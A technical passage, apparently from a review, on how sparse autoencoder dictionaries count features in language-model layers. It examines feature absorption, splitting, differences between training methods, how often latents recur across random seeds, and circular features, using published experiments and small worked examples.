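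In this construction the second column grows longer as δ rises, but that growth isn't the only reason the penalty falls. With the column's length fixed at 1, the penalty on inputs with both features still falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Shi and colleagues also caution that one family of dictionaries cannot show that the best dictionary absorbs. In this small example, however, the triangle inequality shows that no dictionary with atoms of length 1 can have a lower penalty than the absorbing one, because the absorbing dictionary has one atom for each nonzero activation vector.

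Chanin and colleagues observed the same outcome in training. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features varied independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features appear only together with the common one, without changing how often it appeared. The rarer feature's decoder column became a mixture of the two directions, and the common feature's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both.

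The researchers also found a case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent in an early layer seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). It was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. To test whether this second latent carried the first-letter information, they removed its contribution, and the model became much worse at naming the letter. When they first removed only the "starts with S" direction from the latent, removing the rest had no significant effect.

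In this case the overlap was much smaller than 0.71. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for S, but it was about five times as active as the S latent usually was, which made up for the small overlap. If a hundred words starting with S each had a latent with an overlap of 0.12, the capacity of the S feature would still fall from 1 to about 0.41.

Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Average absorption rates rose with both and reached about 0.35. Shi and colleagues point out that these rates depend on three thresholds set by hand, come with no estimate of false positives, and concern only the spelling of first letters. The rates are good evidence that absorption happens in language models, but a poor estimate of how much of a typical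 dictionary it affects.

Bereska and colleagues use the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, partly because this can prevent absorption. It would do so in the example above, because the first latent could no longer subtract the second feature. But tied weights wouldn't prevent the nine-atom dictionary for coloured shapes. With atoms u + v of length √2 and a bias of −1, an autoencoder with tied weights reconstructs every input exactly, at half the penalty of the six axes.

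### When the penalty merges features

A sparsity setting can also be so strict that one latent has to represent several features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) analyses a TopK autoencoder with fewer active latents than active features. Suppose two perpendicular features are active, but only the first one's latent can be active. If that latent's direction lies along the first feature, the second is lost. Tilting the direction slightly towards the second recovers some of it, and the gain is proportional to the tilt. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the loss grows only with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt always lowers the overall loss. The paper concludes that a dictionary with one latent per feature is then no longer the best, so the learned directions overlap even though the features don't.

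A dictionary with fewer latents than features can likewise reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together, which is called hedging. Shi and colleagues add that a merged latent may not be a mistake, because the network itself may have merged the two properties. To tell which happened, researchers need evidence about the network besides the dictionary's reconstruction.

For one simple arrangement, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate the penalty at which merging becomes cheaper. They consider a family of related concepts such as fruits. Each has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is common to all fruits, rᵢ is specific to one of them, and all these vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Suppose an input contains k fruits. A dictionary with one atom per fruit reconstructs it exactly with k active latents. A dictionary with the single atom v needs one active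 latent but loses the specific parts, which gives a squared error of α²k. If the analyst charges λ for each active latent, regardless of its value, the single atom becomes cheaper when λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

With eight fruits, two per input and α = 1, the threshold is 2. The dictionary with the lower loss has eight atoms just below the threshold and one just above it. Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses directly in 30 synthetic settings, and the switch came within 15% of the predicted penalty in all of them. Trained TopK autoencoders were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a general atom alongside the specific ones.

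The theorem compares only these two dictionaries, but an analyst could allow more latents. Eight fruits can form 28 pairs, and a dictionary with one atom per pair would reconstruct every input exactly with a single active latent. It would therefore have a lower loss than both of the others at every penalty. The same activations could thus yield 1, 8 or 28 atoms, depending on the penalty and the maximum dictionary size.

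### Splitting without finer features

As dictionaries grow, broad latents often split into narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents in Gemma-2-2B for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and words beginning with a capital "L". The model may well distinguish between the two, in which case the larger dictionary describes the model in more detail. But splitting can also occur when the model makes no finer distinction.

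*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) demonstrates this with artificial activations in 100 dimensions. Each activation is one of two opposite points, μ or −μ, chosen with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. Both points are at distance 2 from the origin. More than 95% of the resulting vectors can be assigned to the correct point, so a good dictionary would have two atoms, one along μ and the other along −μ. Autoencoders with two latents approximately learn this dictionary when λ is between 1 and 3.

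The researchers then asked whether a larger autoencoder would have a lower loss with a different dictionary. Training one couldn't answer this for unlimited data, because a trained autoencoder reflects the particular sample it has seen, so they built a random dictionary of 1,000 latents instead. They drew its encoder directions from a scaled copy of the data distribution, gave all latents the same bias, and tuned only the scale for each λ. This random dictionary had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty up to about 7. Above that, the comparison was no longer meaningful because the two-latent dictionary responded to fewer than 2% of inputs. Autoencoders trained with many latents also used many of them.

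The size of the noise helps to explain why. The average squared length of an activation vector is 104, of which 100 comes from noise. Two atoms along the line through μ and −μ can account for at most 5 of the 104, whereas a thousand atoms in various directions can also reconstruct some of the noise. The extra latents therefore describe part of the activations, but not a part that the experimenters would call a feature. A penalty based only on the number of active latents and their sizes can't separate these latents from the ones that represent features.

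Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. The order of the names has only two values, but at least ten latents shared the information. Each responded to a small, mostly separate group of sentences with no apparent common theme. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether such latents have distinct roles in the network, so these latents may split one feature needlessly or reflect a distinction that nobody has yet recognised.

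### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed two tests of what larger dictionaries add. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, each twice as large as the one before, with the same training data and sparsity penalty. The first test, called stitching, inserts a latent from a large autoencoder into a small one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied information that the small autoencoder lacked, and the researchers call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small autoencoder already represented that information, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

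Latents were sorted by their decoder directions because testing every combination would have taken too long. A latent counted as novel if its cosine with every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest autoencoder reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary had no comparable latent. Differences between training runs probably explain little of this, since only 6% of latents counted as novel when two dictionaries of equal size were compared.

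Adding reconstruction latents represented the same information twice, so the researchers swapped them in instead. They grouped similar latents from both dictionaries and, in each group, replaced the latents from the smaller dictionary with those from the larger. This almost always reduced the number of active latents. They could move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by first adding novel latents and then swapping these groups.

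Some reconstruction latents resembled *several* latents in the smaller dictionary, as the atom for blue squares resembles those for blue and for square. For the second test, Leask and colleagues therefore trained another sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four to reconstruct each direction, which explained 55% of the directions' variance. It split a latent for Albert Einstein, for example, into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

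The parts also resembled latents from ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retrained its encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are often not atomic, so increasing the size is unlikely to produce a canonical basis.

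The evidence that small dictionaries leave information out is fairly strong, but both tests have limits. Similarity between latents varies continuously, so the number counted as novel depends on the cut-off, which Leask and colleagues set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2. A reduction in error also doesn't prove that a latent corresponds to a feature, since the thousand latents in the Gaussian example reduced the error by fitting noise.

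The meta-SAE leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, and as Shi and colleagues note, it reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. Its result also depends on its own dictionary size. A meta-SAE with six atoms could break the nine combinations of colour and shape into their parts. One with nine atoms could use one atom for each combination, at a lower penalty, and every latent would then look atomic. In the same way, a meta-SAE with 49,152 atoms could have copied the whole GPT-2 dictionary. The finding that latents can be broken down thus depends on allowing far fewer parts than latents. It shows that part of the dictionary has a more compact description, but doesn't establish that the network uses the smaller parts.

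These results make a larger count from a larger dictionary ambiguous as a measure of superposition. Novel latents may reveal features that the smaller dictionary missed, in which case the earlier measurement was too low, but splits and combinations raise the count without adding information. Reconstruction error gives no obvious point at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. In the GPT-2 experiments, it still fell by about 6% at the last doubling, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task, but the best size for detecting a property from the latents differed between datasets.

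### Does the count level off?

Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. They tested whether effective features behave the same way, using small networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each input had 12 bits and a signal selecting one of three tasks. The network had to output whether that task's four bits contained an odd number of ones. The researchers trained dictionaries with between 32 and 1,024 latents and set λ to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10.

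With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.01, the number of effective features kept growing with dictionary size, but at 0.1 and above it levelled off. Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth at 0.01 to feature splitting and conclude that, with appropriate regularisation, they are measuring the network's own structure. If they are right, a count from a dictionary of one size would be meaningful as long as the penalty is strong enough.

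A plateau rules out unlimited growth over the sizes and penalties tested. But a count can also level off because the penalty outweighs the benefit of using more latents. At λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether, which also produces a flat count. Calling λ = 0.1 appropriate because the count levels off there would assume what the experiment is supposed to show. The parity task provides independent grounds for choosing a penalty, because the experimenters know roughly how many features could be meaningful, but a language model does not.

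The position of the threshold also depends on the scale of the activations, which can change in a ReLU layer without affecting the network's function. Suppose the activations of the 64 neurons become ten times larger and their outgoing weights ten times smaller. At λ = 0.1, an autoencoder scaled to match has the loss

100‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.1 × 10‖z‖₁ = 100(‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.01‖z‖₁)

where h, ĥ and z are the values before scaling. Minimising this is the same as minimising the original loss at λ = 0.01. An analyst who keeps the penalty at 0.1 would therefore find a plateau in one network and continued growth in another that computes exactly the same function. Scaling all activations to a standard average length before training would remove this particular problem.

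Even a plateau that appears at many penalties may not match the number of features the analyst had in mind. The coloured shapes are an extreme example. Once the dictionary has nine atoms, no additional latent can reduce the loss at any λ, so the count would level off at nine for every penalty weak enough to leave the latents active. Nine is the number of colour and shape combinations in the data, but the layer has only six axes that vary with colour and shape. If the analyst removed one combination from the inputs, the plateau would drop to eight without any change in the network.

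The largest dictionary in the parity experiment had 1,024 latents, too few to have one for each of the 12,288 possible inputs (three tasks with 12 bits). The plateau in the count therefore shows that further splitting stopped helping over the range of dictionary sizes and penalties tested. To attribute the plateau to the network, we would also want the count to level off at the same value when the penalty, the scale of the activations and the mixture of inputs change.

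Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether widening the dictionary reveals existing features or creates new ones. They suggest that latents which always occur together are probably fragments of one feature, and that future measures could count them as one. This might help with some kinds of splitting, but not with the coloured shapes, because no two of the nine combinations ever occur in the same input.

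### Comparing networks under the same settings

Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings because they expect changing the settings to shift all the counts systematically. Their best evidence comes from 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. Measurements from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' weights. The correlation stayed high across most of the penalties and dictionary sizes they tried, but fell when the dictionary was very large or the penalty very strong.

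This is good evidence that the measure can rank layers in the right order. However, the features in these toy models varied independently, as they did when Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder recovered its features perfectly. The toy models lacked the hierarchies and recurring combinations of features that cause absorption and composite latents.

With such structure, the ranking of layers can depend on the size of the dictionary. For example, a second layer of width six might have seven equally common features, each with its own direction, with exactly one active on each input. With seven latents, this layer has a ψ of 7/6, or about 1.17. Seven latents allow no higher value, so the coloured-shape layer cannot exceed it. With nine or more latents, the coloured-shape layer reaches 1.5 while the second layer stays at 1.17. The coloured-shape layer therefore ranks higher only with the larger dictionary,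 even though each comparison uses the same settings for both layers.

Such a reversal can happen only if the layers differ in how their features combine. Comparisons should be safer between networks that process similar inputs in similar ways, such as two checkpoints from one training run, provided the scale of the activations doesn't change much between them. An analyst can check whether the order stays the same by repeating the comparison at several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties.

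The caution about absolute values also applies to the Pythia-70M measurement. Bereska and colleagues used a published dictionary with 32,768 latents for each layer. Their text reports 5,600 effective features, about 11 for each of the layer's 512 dimensions, but the caption of their figure gives a peak of 10,000 for the same layer, about 20 per dimension. The two counts differ by a factor of almost two, even though the dictionary's size and penalty are the same for both. The researchers found that the count levelled off after 20,000 samples as they added text. This check addresses sampling error but doesn't show whether a dictionary of another size would give the same count.

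## Different dictionary methods and random seeds

Two dictionaries can differ even if they have the same size and number of active latents and are trained on the same activations. Their training losses may preserve different things, or their training runs may start from different random weights.

### Training on the network's output

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a layer has activations h = (a, b), where b has a hundred times the variance of a and the next layer uses only a. Almost all of the squared error at the start of training comes from b, so a dictionary of limited size will use most of its latents to reconstruct b.

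Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, change what the autoencoder has to preserve. They freeze the network, replace h with the reconstruction ĥ, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-word probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y. The loss is

KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. In the example, errors in b would cost nothing. More generally, for a small error e = h − ĥ the divergence is about ½eᵀGe, where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to each direction of h. The ordinary loss uses eᵀe. End-to-end training therefore weights errors much as a stretch of the coordinates would, except that G differs from input to input.

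A dictionary trained this way might produce the right output through different computations from those of the original network. In the experiments, end-to-end dictionaries reproduced the activations of later layers much worse than ordinary ones did, a sign that this was happening. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a downstream variant, which adds the squared error at every later layer to the loss.

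They compared the three methods on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, starting with 46,080 latents each time. A latent counted as active if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The first comparison uses dictionaries that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts, and the second uses dictionaries with a similar L0, the average number of latents that fire on each token.

| | Ordinary | End-to-end | Downstream variant |
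|---|---|---|---|
| *Similar harm to predictions* | | | |
| L0 | 69 | 28 | 37 |
| Active latents | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Active latents per dimension | 34 | 29 | 20 |
| *Similar L0* | | | |
| L0 | 43 | 40 | 37 |
| Active latents | 21,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Active latents per dimension | 27 | 33 | 20 |

Counting active latents as features would give between 20 and 34 features per dimension in the same layer. The ordinary dictionary has more active latents than the end-to-end one in the first comparison and fewer in the second, so which method has more depends on what the analyst holds equal. In layer 2, the ordinary dictionary had 41,000 active latents in the first comparison and 18,000 in the second. Raising the learning rate also reduced the number of active latents at the same level of performance for all three methods.

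The overlap between atoms also differed across dictionaries. For each atom, Braun and colleagues found the most similar other atom in the same dictionary. In the first comparison, the ordinary dictionary's average cosine similarity between these pairs was 0.17 higher than the end-to-end dictionary's and 0.04 higher than the downstream variant's.

### A region with 593 latents or two

The most striking difference between the methods appeared in layer 10. Braun and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map that places similar dictionary directions close together. One region held 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only two from the downstream variant. These latents shared no obvious theme, but they all pointed partly away from the direction in which the activations varied most. That direction mainly reflects very large activations at the first position of a text, with smaller outliers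 at the markers between documents.

To test whether the network uses this direction, the researchers replaced the activations' component along it with the component from a different text, at every position after the first. The output probabilities changed by a divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. The downstream variant reproduced the component almost perfectly at the first position, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction, but poorly elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.26. It therefore dropped variation that hardly affects the output, while the ordinary dictionary kept it.

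This is good evidence that an ordinary dictionary can devote many latents to something the network barely uses. However, the 593 latents point only partly away from the direction, and some have a recognisable meaning, so they are not 593 copies of one useless feature. The ordinary dictionary had about 33,000 active latents in this layer and the downstream variant about 25,000, so the region accounts for only roughly 7% of the gap. The imbalance can also run the other way, as in a region of the layer 6 map that mostly concerns the markers between documents, which held 48 latents from the downstream variant and two from the ordinary dictionary.

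The additive model treats h as a sum of feature directions, but end-to-end training, unlike ordinary dictionary training, doesn't require the latents to add up to h. In layer 6, the end-to-end reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations at positions after the first. This barely degraded the output because the later layers normalise their input. For an end-to-end dictionary, the number of latents divided by m therefore reflects how many directions are needed to approximate the output, which could be much smaller than the number needed to describe the layer.

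### Deciding when two latents match

Comparing dictionaries from different random seeds requires a rule for matching their latents, since the order of the latents is arbitrary. Leask and colleagues match each latent to the nearest decoder direction in the other dictionary if the cosine is at least 0.7, so several latents can share a partner. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents one-to-one. They use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

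The two dictionaries for coloured shapes show how much the matching rule can affect measured agreement. The atom for blue squares has a cosine of 0.707 with both the blue axis and the square axis. At a threshold of 0.7, matching each combination to its nearest axis finds a match for all nine combinations, while one-to-one pairing can match only six because there are only six axes. At a threshold of 0.71, nothing matches under either rule. The agreement between the same two dictionaries is therefore 100%, 67% or 0%, depending on the threshold and the pairing rule.

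Latents can also be compared by when they are active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can give the opposite answer from comparing directions, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. Two latents can have the same direction but fire on different inputs, or always fire together along perpendicular directions. In practice, the two comparisons seem to disagree less for latents whose directions are already similar. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

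Any yes-or-no rule for matching latents misses partial matches. Suvorikova and colleagues instead spread each latent's energy (its average squared activation) over the latents of the other dictionary so that the total mismatch in activation patterns stays low. In a small model trained on children's stories, they compared two latents from different runs that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. The second latent apparently covered everything the first did and much more.

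### From 94% agreement to 30%

Estimates of how many latents reappear when a dictionary is trained again with a different random seed vary widely. Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found no match for 6% of latents, which implies that 94% reappeared. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% reappeared in one network and 30% in another. They trained both dictionaries in each pair on the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

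In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, again varying only the initial weights, and counted how often each latent from one run had a match in the others. The average was about 75%, which falls between the extremes above.

| Network and layer | Type of dictionary | Latents | Matching rule, at cosine 0.7 | Latents with a match |
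|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | ReLU with L1 penalty | equal in both runs | nearest decoder direction | 94% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | TopK | 16,384 | nearest decoder direction | about 75% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward output | TopK | 32,768 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | TopK | 131,072 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |

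The matching rule probably explains little of the gap, although it did affect the results for the coloured shapes. When Paulo and Belrose matched each latent to its nearest direction instead of using the Hungarian algorithm, the share of matched latents hardly changed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well may lower the figures somewhat, but encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated.

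All four cases use the same threshold, so it alone cannot explain the gap, but it does affect each figure. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose standard for calling two directions the same, although unrelated directions in hundreds of dimensions would almost never meet it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter threshold reduced agreement for every type of dictionary but did not change how the types ranked.

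Dictionary size has a clearer effect. On the same layer of Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries. Agreement also fell when they allowed more latents to be active at once, and rose with longer training. They suggest that earlier work on GPT-2, including that of Braun and colleagues, found more than 90% agreement partly because it used smaller dictionaries. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Braun and colleagues' dictionaries started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia dictionaries, and ended with about 26,000 active ones.

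The other part of Paulo and Belrose's explanation is the type of dictionary. They found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the type in Leask and colleagues' comparison, agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this with 16,384 latents in a single layer. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. With about 60 latents active at once, 81% of the L1 dictionary's latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK.

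The L1 dictionary also explained less of the activations' variance, 83% instead of 89%, and an easier task might produce more agreement. However, dictionaries that fit about equally well still differ. An L1 dictionary that explained 85.6% of the variance had 76% stable latents, while a TopK dictionary that explained 86.2% had 62%. The L1 dictionary used 91 active latents and the TopK dictionary 32, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the method. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, also had fewer unstable latents than TopK at the same explained variance, 4% against 12%.

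Studies disagree about whether L1 or TopK dictionaries are more consistent across random seeds. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues that found TopK dictionaries more consistent. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. A latent that never fires receives little or no training, so it may keep a random direction that has no counterpart in another run. Including or excluding these latents can therefore change the measured agreement.

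Size and type could plausibly produce most of the gap between 94% and 30%. But the four results also come from different networks, layers and training runs, so they do not show how much each factor contributes.

Paulo and Belrose used a language model to describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent fired. Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many that failed to recur also scored well, so they are not simply noise. One latent without a good match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was correct 87% of the time.

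### Agreement from a shared starting point

Some methods appear to remove the dependence on the seed. An archetypal dictionary restricts every atom to a weighted average of fixed points, usually the centres of clusters of activations. Fel and colleagues, who introduced this type of dictionary, reported that it was more stable than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the stability to how the atoms are initialised. The clustering produces the same centres for every seed, and each atom starts at one of them, so two runs begin training with identical dictionaries.

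To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK autoencoders the same starting directions, without restricting the atoms afterwards. They measured agreement by the average cosine distance between matched atoms, which is 0 for identical dictionaries. In a layer of Pythia-160M, the distance was 0.11 for these autoencoders, 0.17 for archetypal ones and 0.20 for ordinary ones with random starting directions. The autoencoders with a shared start and no restriction also agreed most closely in an image model, where the three distances were 0.07, 0.24 and 0.43.

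Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal dictionaries from different random directions. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. Ordinary TopK dictionaries reached 0.17 over the same number of tokens, so the restriction slowed convergence, although it was meant to promote it. The experiments cover one language-model layer and one class of images, and they did not vary the settings, so the restriction may still help elsewhere. But agreement between runs with the same starting point is weak evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

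The same problem affects other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a published collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, that all its dictionaries started from the same seed. They think this may explain why another team could match latents between adjacent layers. McCann's closely matching dictionaries may be a similar case.

An offset shared by all the activations can also inflate agreement. If every direction is the same large vector plus a small individual part, all the cosines are close to 1, whatever the individual parts are. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average cosine between cluster centres in Pythia-160M fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 is therefore easier to reach when the analyst doesn't subtract the mean.

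### The same count from different directions

Two runs can match in the number of latents, in their directions, or only in the subspace those directions span. Suppose some of a layer's activations lie in a plane and are spread evenly around the origin. Three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two of them active. Rotating all three by 60 degrees gives another dictionary that works equally well. Each new atom has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old ones, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both dictionaries span the same plane and have the same ψ, and each has three atoms with a capacity of 2/3 per atom.

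Changing the random seed hardly affected the overall training results of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end dictionaries, but it led to quite different directions. An analyst who checked only the summary statistics could easily have missed this. Ordinary dictionaries and the downstream variant found similar directions with both seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for stable subspaces underlying the unstable latents of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions effectively spans, was 59% to 65% of the layer's width for the unstable latents and about 80% for the stable ones. The subspace that best fitted the unstable latents of one run also fitted those of other runs well.

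This result is partly expected, because two subspaces that each fill 60% of a space must share at least 20% of its dimensions. The researchers found stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It worked about as well on dictionaries from other seeds, with an F1 score of about 0.7, even though only a tenth of the latents were unstable. The unstable latents of different runs therefore seem to occupy the same region of activation space.

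Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial example to show how different seeds could produce different latents. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and the other 20 lying in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The learned directions for those 20 still lay in a similar subspace from run to run. The researchers caution that instability in real networks may have other causes too.

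The 20 features in this example had definite directions because the experimenters had put them there, so unstable latents don't prove that a network lacks definite features in that region. Stable latents don't prove that it has them either, because even if every run on the coloured shapes found the same nine combinations, each atom would still be made up of a colour and a shape.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that the starting weights and the regularisation will affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on subspaces. It also notes that an autoencoder's output stays the same if the latents are reordered, or if a latent's activations are doubled and its decoder column is halved. This rescaling leaves the latent's direction unchanged but increases its share of the total activation, and ψ depends on those shares. Two equivalent dictionaries can therefore have different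 values of ψ unless the analyst fixes the length of the decoder columns.

With that length fixed, ψ may vary less between seeds than the dictionaries do. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the dictionary latents for three language models by energy. The weakest latents, which together carried 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between seeds. The strongest, which carried half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29%. Weak latents add little to ψ, so many of them could change without affecting it much. A ψ that stays the same with a new seed would then mainly reflect the strong latents.

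Keeping the latents that recur across runs can make a dictionary more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, a number they chose themselves. They then trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary and had fewer unstable latents. Even this brief training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

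Keeping every distinct latent from all the runs would give a much higher count. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 latents, or about 43 for each of the layer's 768 dimensions. About 35% of the latents in each dictionary had no match in any of the others. These unmatched latents alone total more than 100,000, or over 130 per dimension.

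## Curved features counted as one or as many

The counts so far assume that each feature has a single direction. Some properties, such as the month or the number of characters in a line, have many ordered values, and networks can represent these values along a circle or another curve. An analyst can count such a curve as one multidimensional feature or as many one-dimensional features.

### One circle or twelve months

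Suppose a layer of width two represents the month as a point on a circle of radius 1, with the twelve months 30 degrees apart. If a feature may have two dimensions, the layer has one feature and no superposition, since a linear decoder can read the point's two coordinates along perpendicular axes. If every feature must have a single direction, the layer has twelve features, each with the value 1 in its own month and 0 in the others. Both descriptions give the same activations.

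| | One two-dimensional feature | Twelve one-dimensional features |
|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension | 0.5 | 6 |
| Capacity of each direction | 1 | 1/6 |
| Packing degree, ReLU decoder | 0 | 6 |
| Packing degree, linear decoder | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU decoder takes the inner product of the activations with a month's direction, subtracts 0.87 (the cosine of 30 degrees), sets negative results to zero and rescales. This gives 1 for the right month and 0 for all the others. A linear decoder explains only 18% of each month's variance. The same kind of ReLU decoder could read 365 dates from the circle, or 182.5 per dimension, but it would have to magnify small differences nearly 7,000 times, so a little noise in the activations would ruin the result.

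If features can have several dimensions, we need a rule for when to count something as one feature, because otherwise an analyst could call the whole layer a single feature with m dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent. Dog breeds are reducible if each has its own axis, because a dog has only one breed. A full circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

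Taken literally, the rule would not count the twelve months as one feature, because a line through any two of them contains a sixth of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores, one for how strongly the coordinates depend on each other and one for the share of the data close to a line. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the dependence was 0.95 bits and the share near a line was 48%. They acknowledge that the degree of reducibility given by such scores may be subjective, so counting the circle as one feature still requires a cut-off.

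### Covering a circle with atoms

A dictionary of one-dimensional atoms can only approximate a circle if it uses one atom at a time. Suppose the inputs cover the whole circle, and the analyst allows one active atom per input but fits its coefficient freely. If the nearest atom is at an angle θ from the input's activations, the best coefficient is cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ. With N evenly spaced atoms, the worst angle is π/N, so keeping the squared error at or below e takes about

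N = π / arcsin(√e)

atoms. For e = 0.01 this is 32 atoms, and for e = 0.0001 it is 315. If the inputs are spread evenly, ψ is 16 in the first case and 157.5 in the second. The number of atoms grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks, although the circle and the activations stay the same.

With two active atoms per input, a few atoms can reconstruct every point exactly, but a larger dictionary can still lower the sparsity penalty. If each point is a weighted sum of its two nearest atoms, the average L1 penalty is 1.27λ with four atoms, 1.05λ with eight and 1.006λ with 24. It cannot fall below λ, so later atoms reduce it very little.

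Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this in training. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) They trained ReLU autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The larger autoencoders divided the circle into shorter arcs and had a slightly lower loss. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

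When the radius varied as well as the angle, however, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the manifold. This is probably because a ReLU latent fires when an inner product exceeds a threshold, so the range of angles it covers depends on the radius. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent covers an arc of about 52 degrees at radius 1 and 127 degrees at radius 2, and it never fires at radius 0.5.

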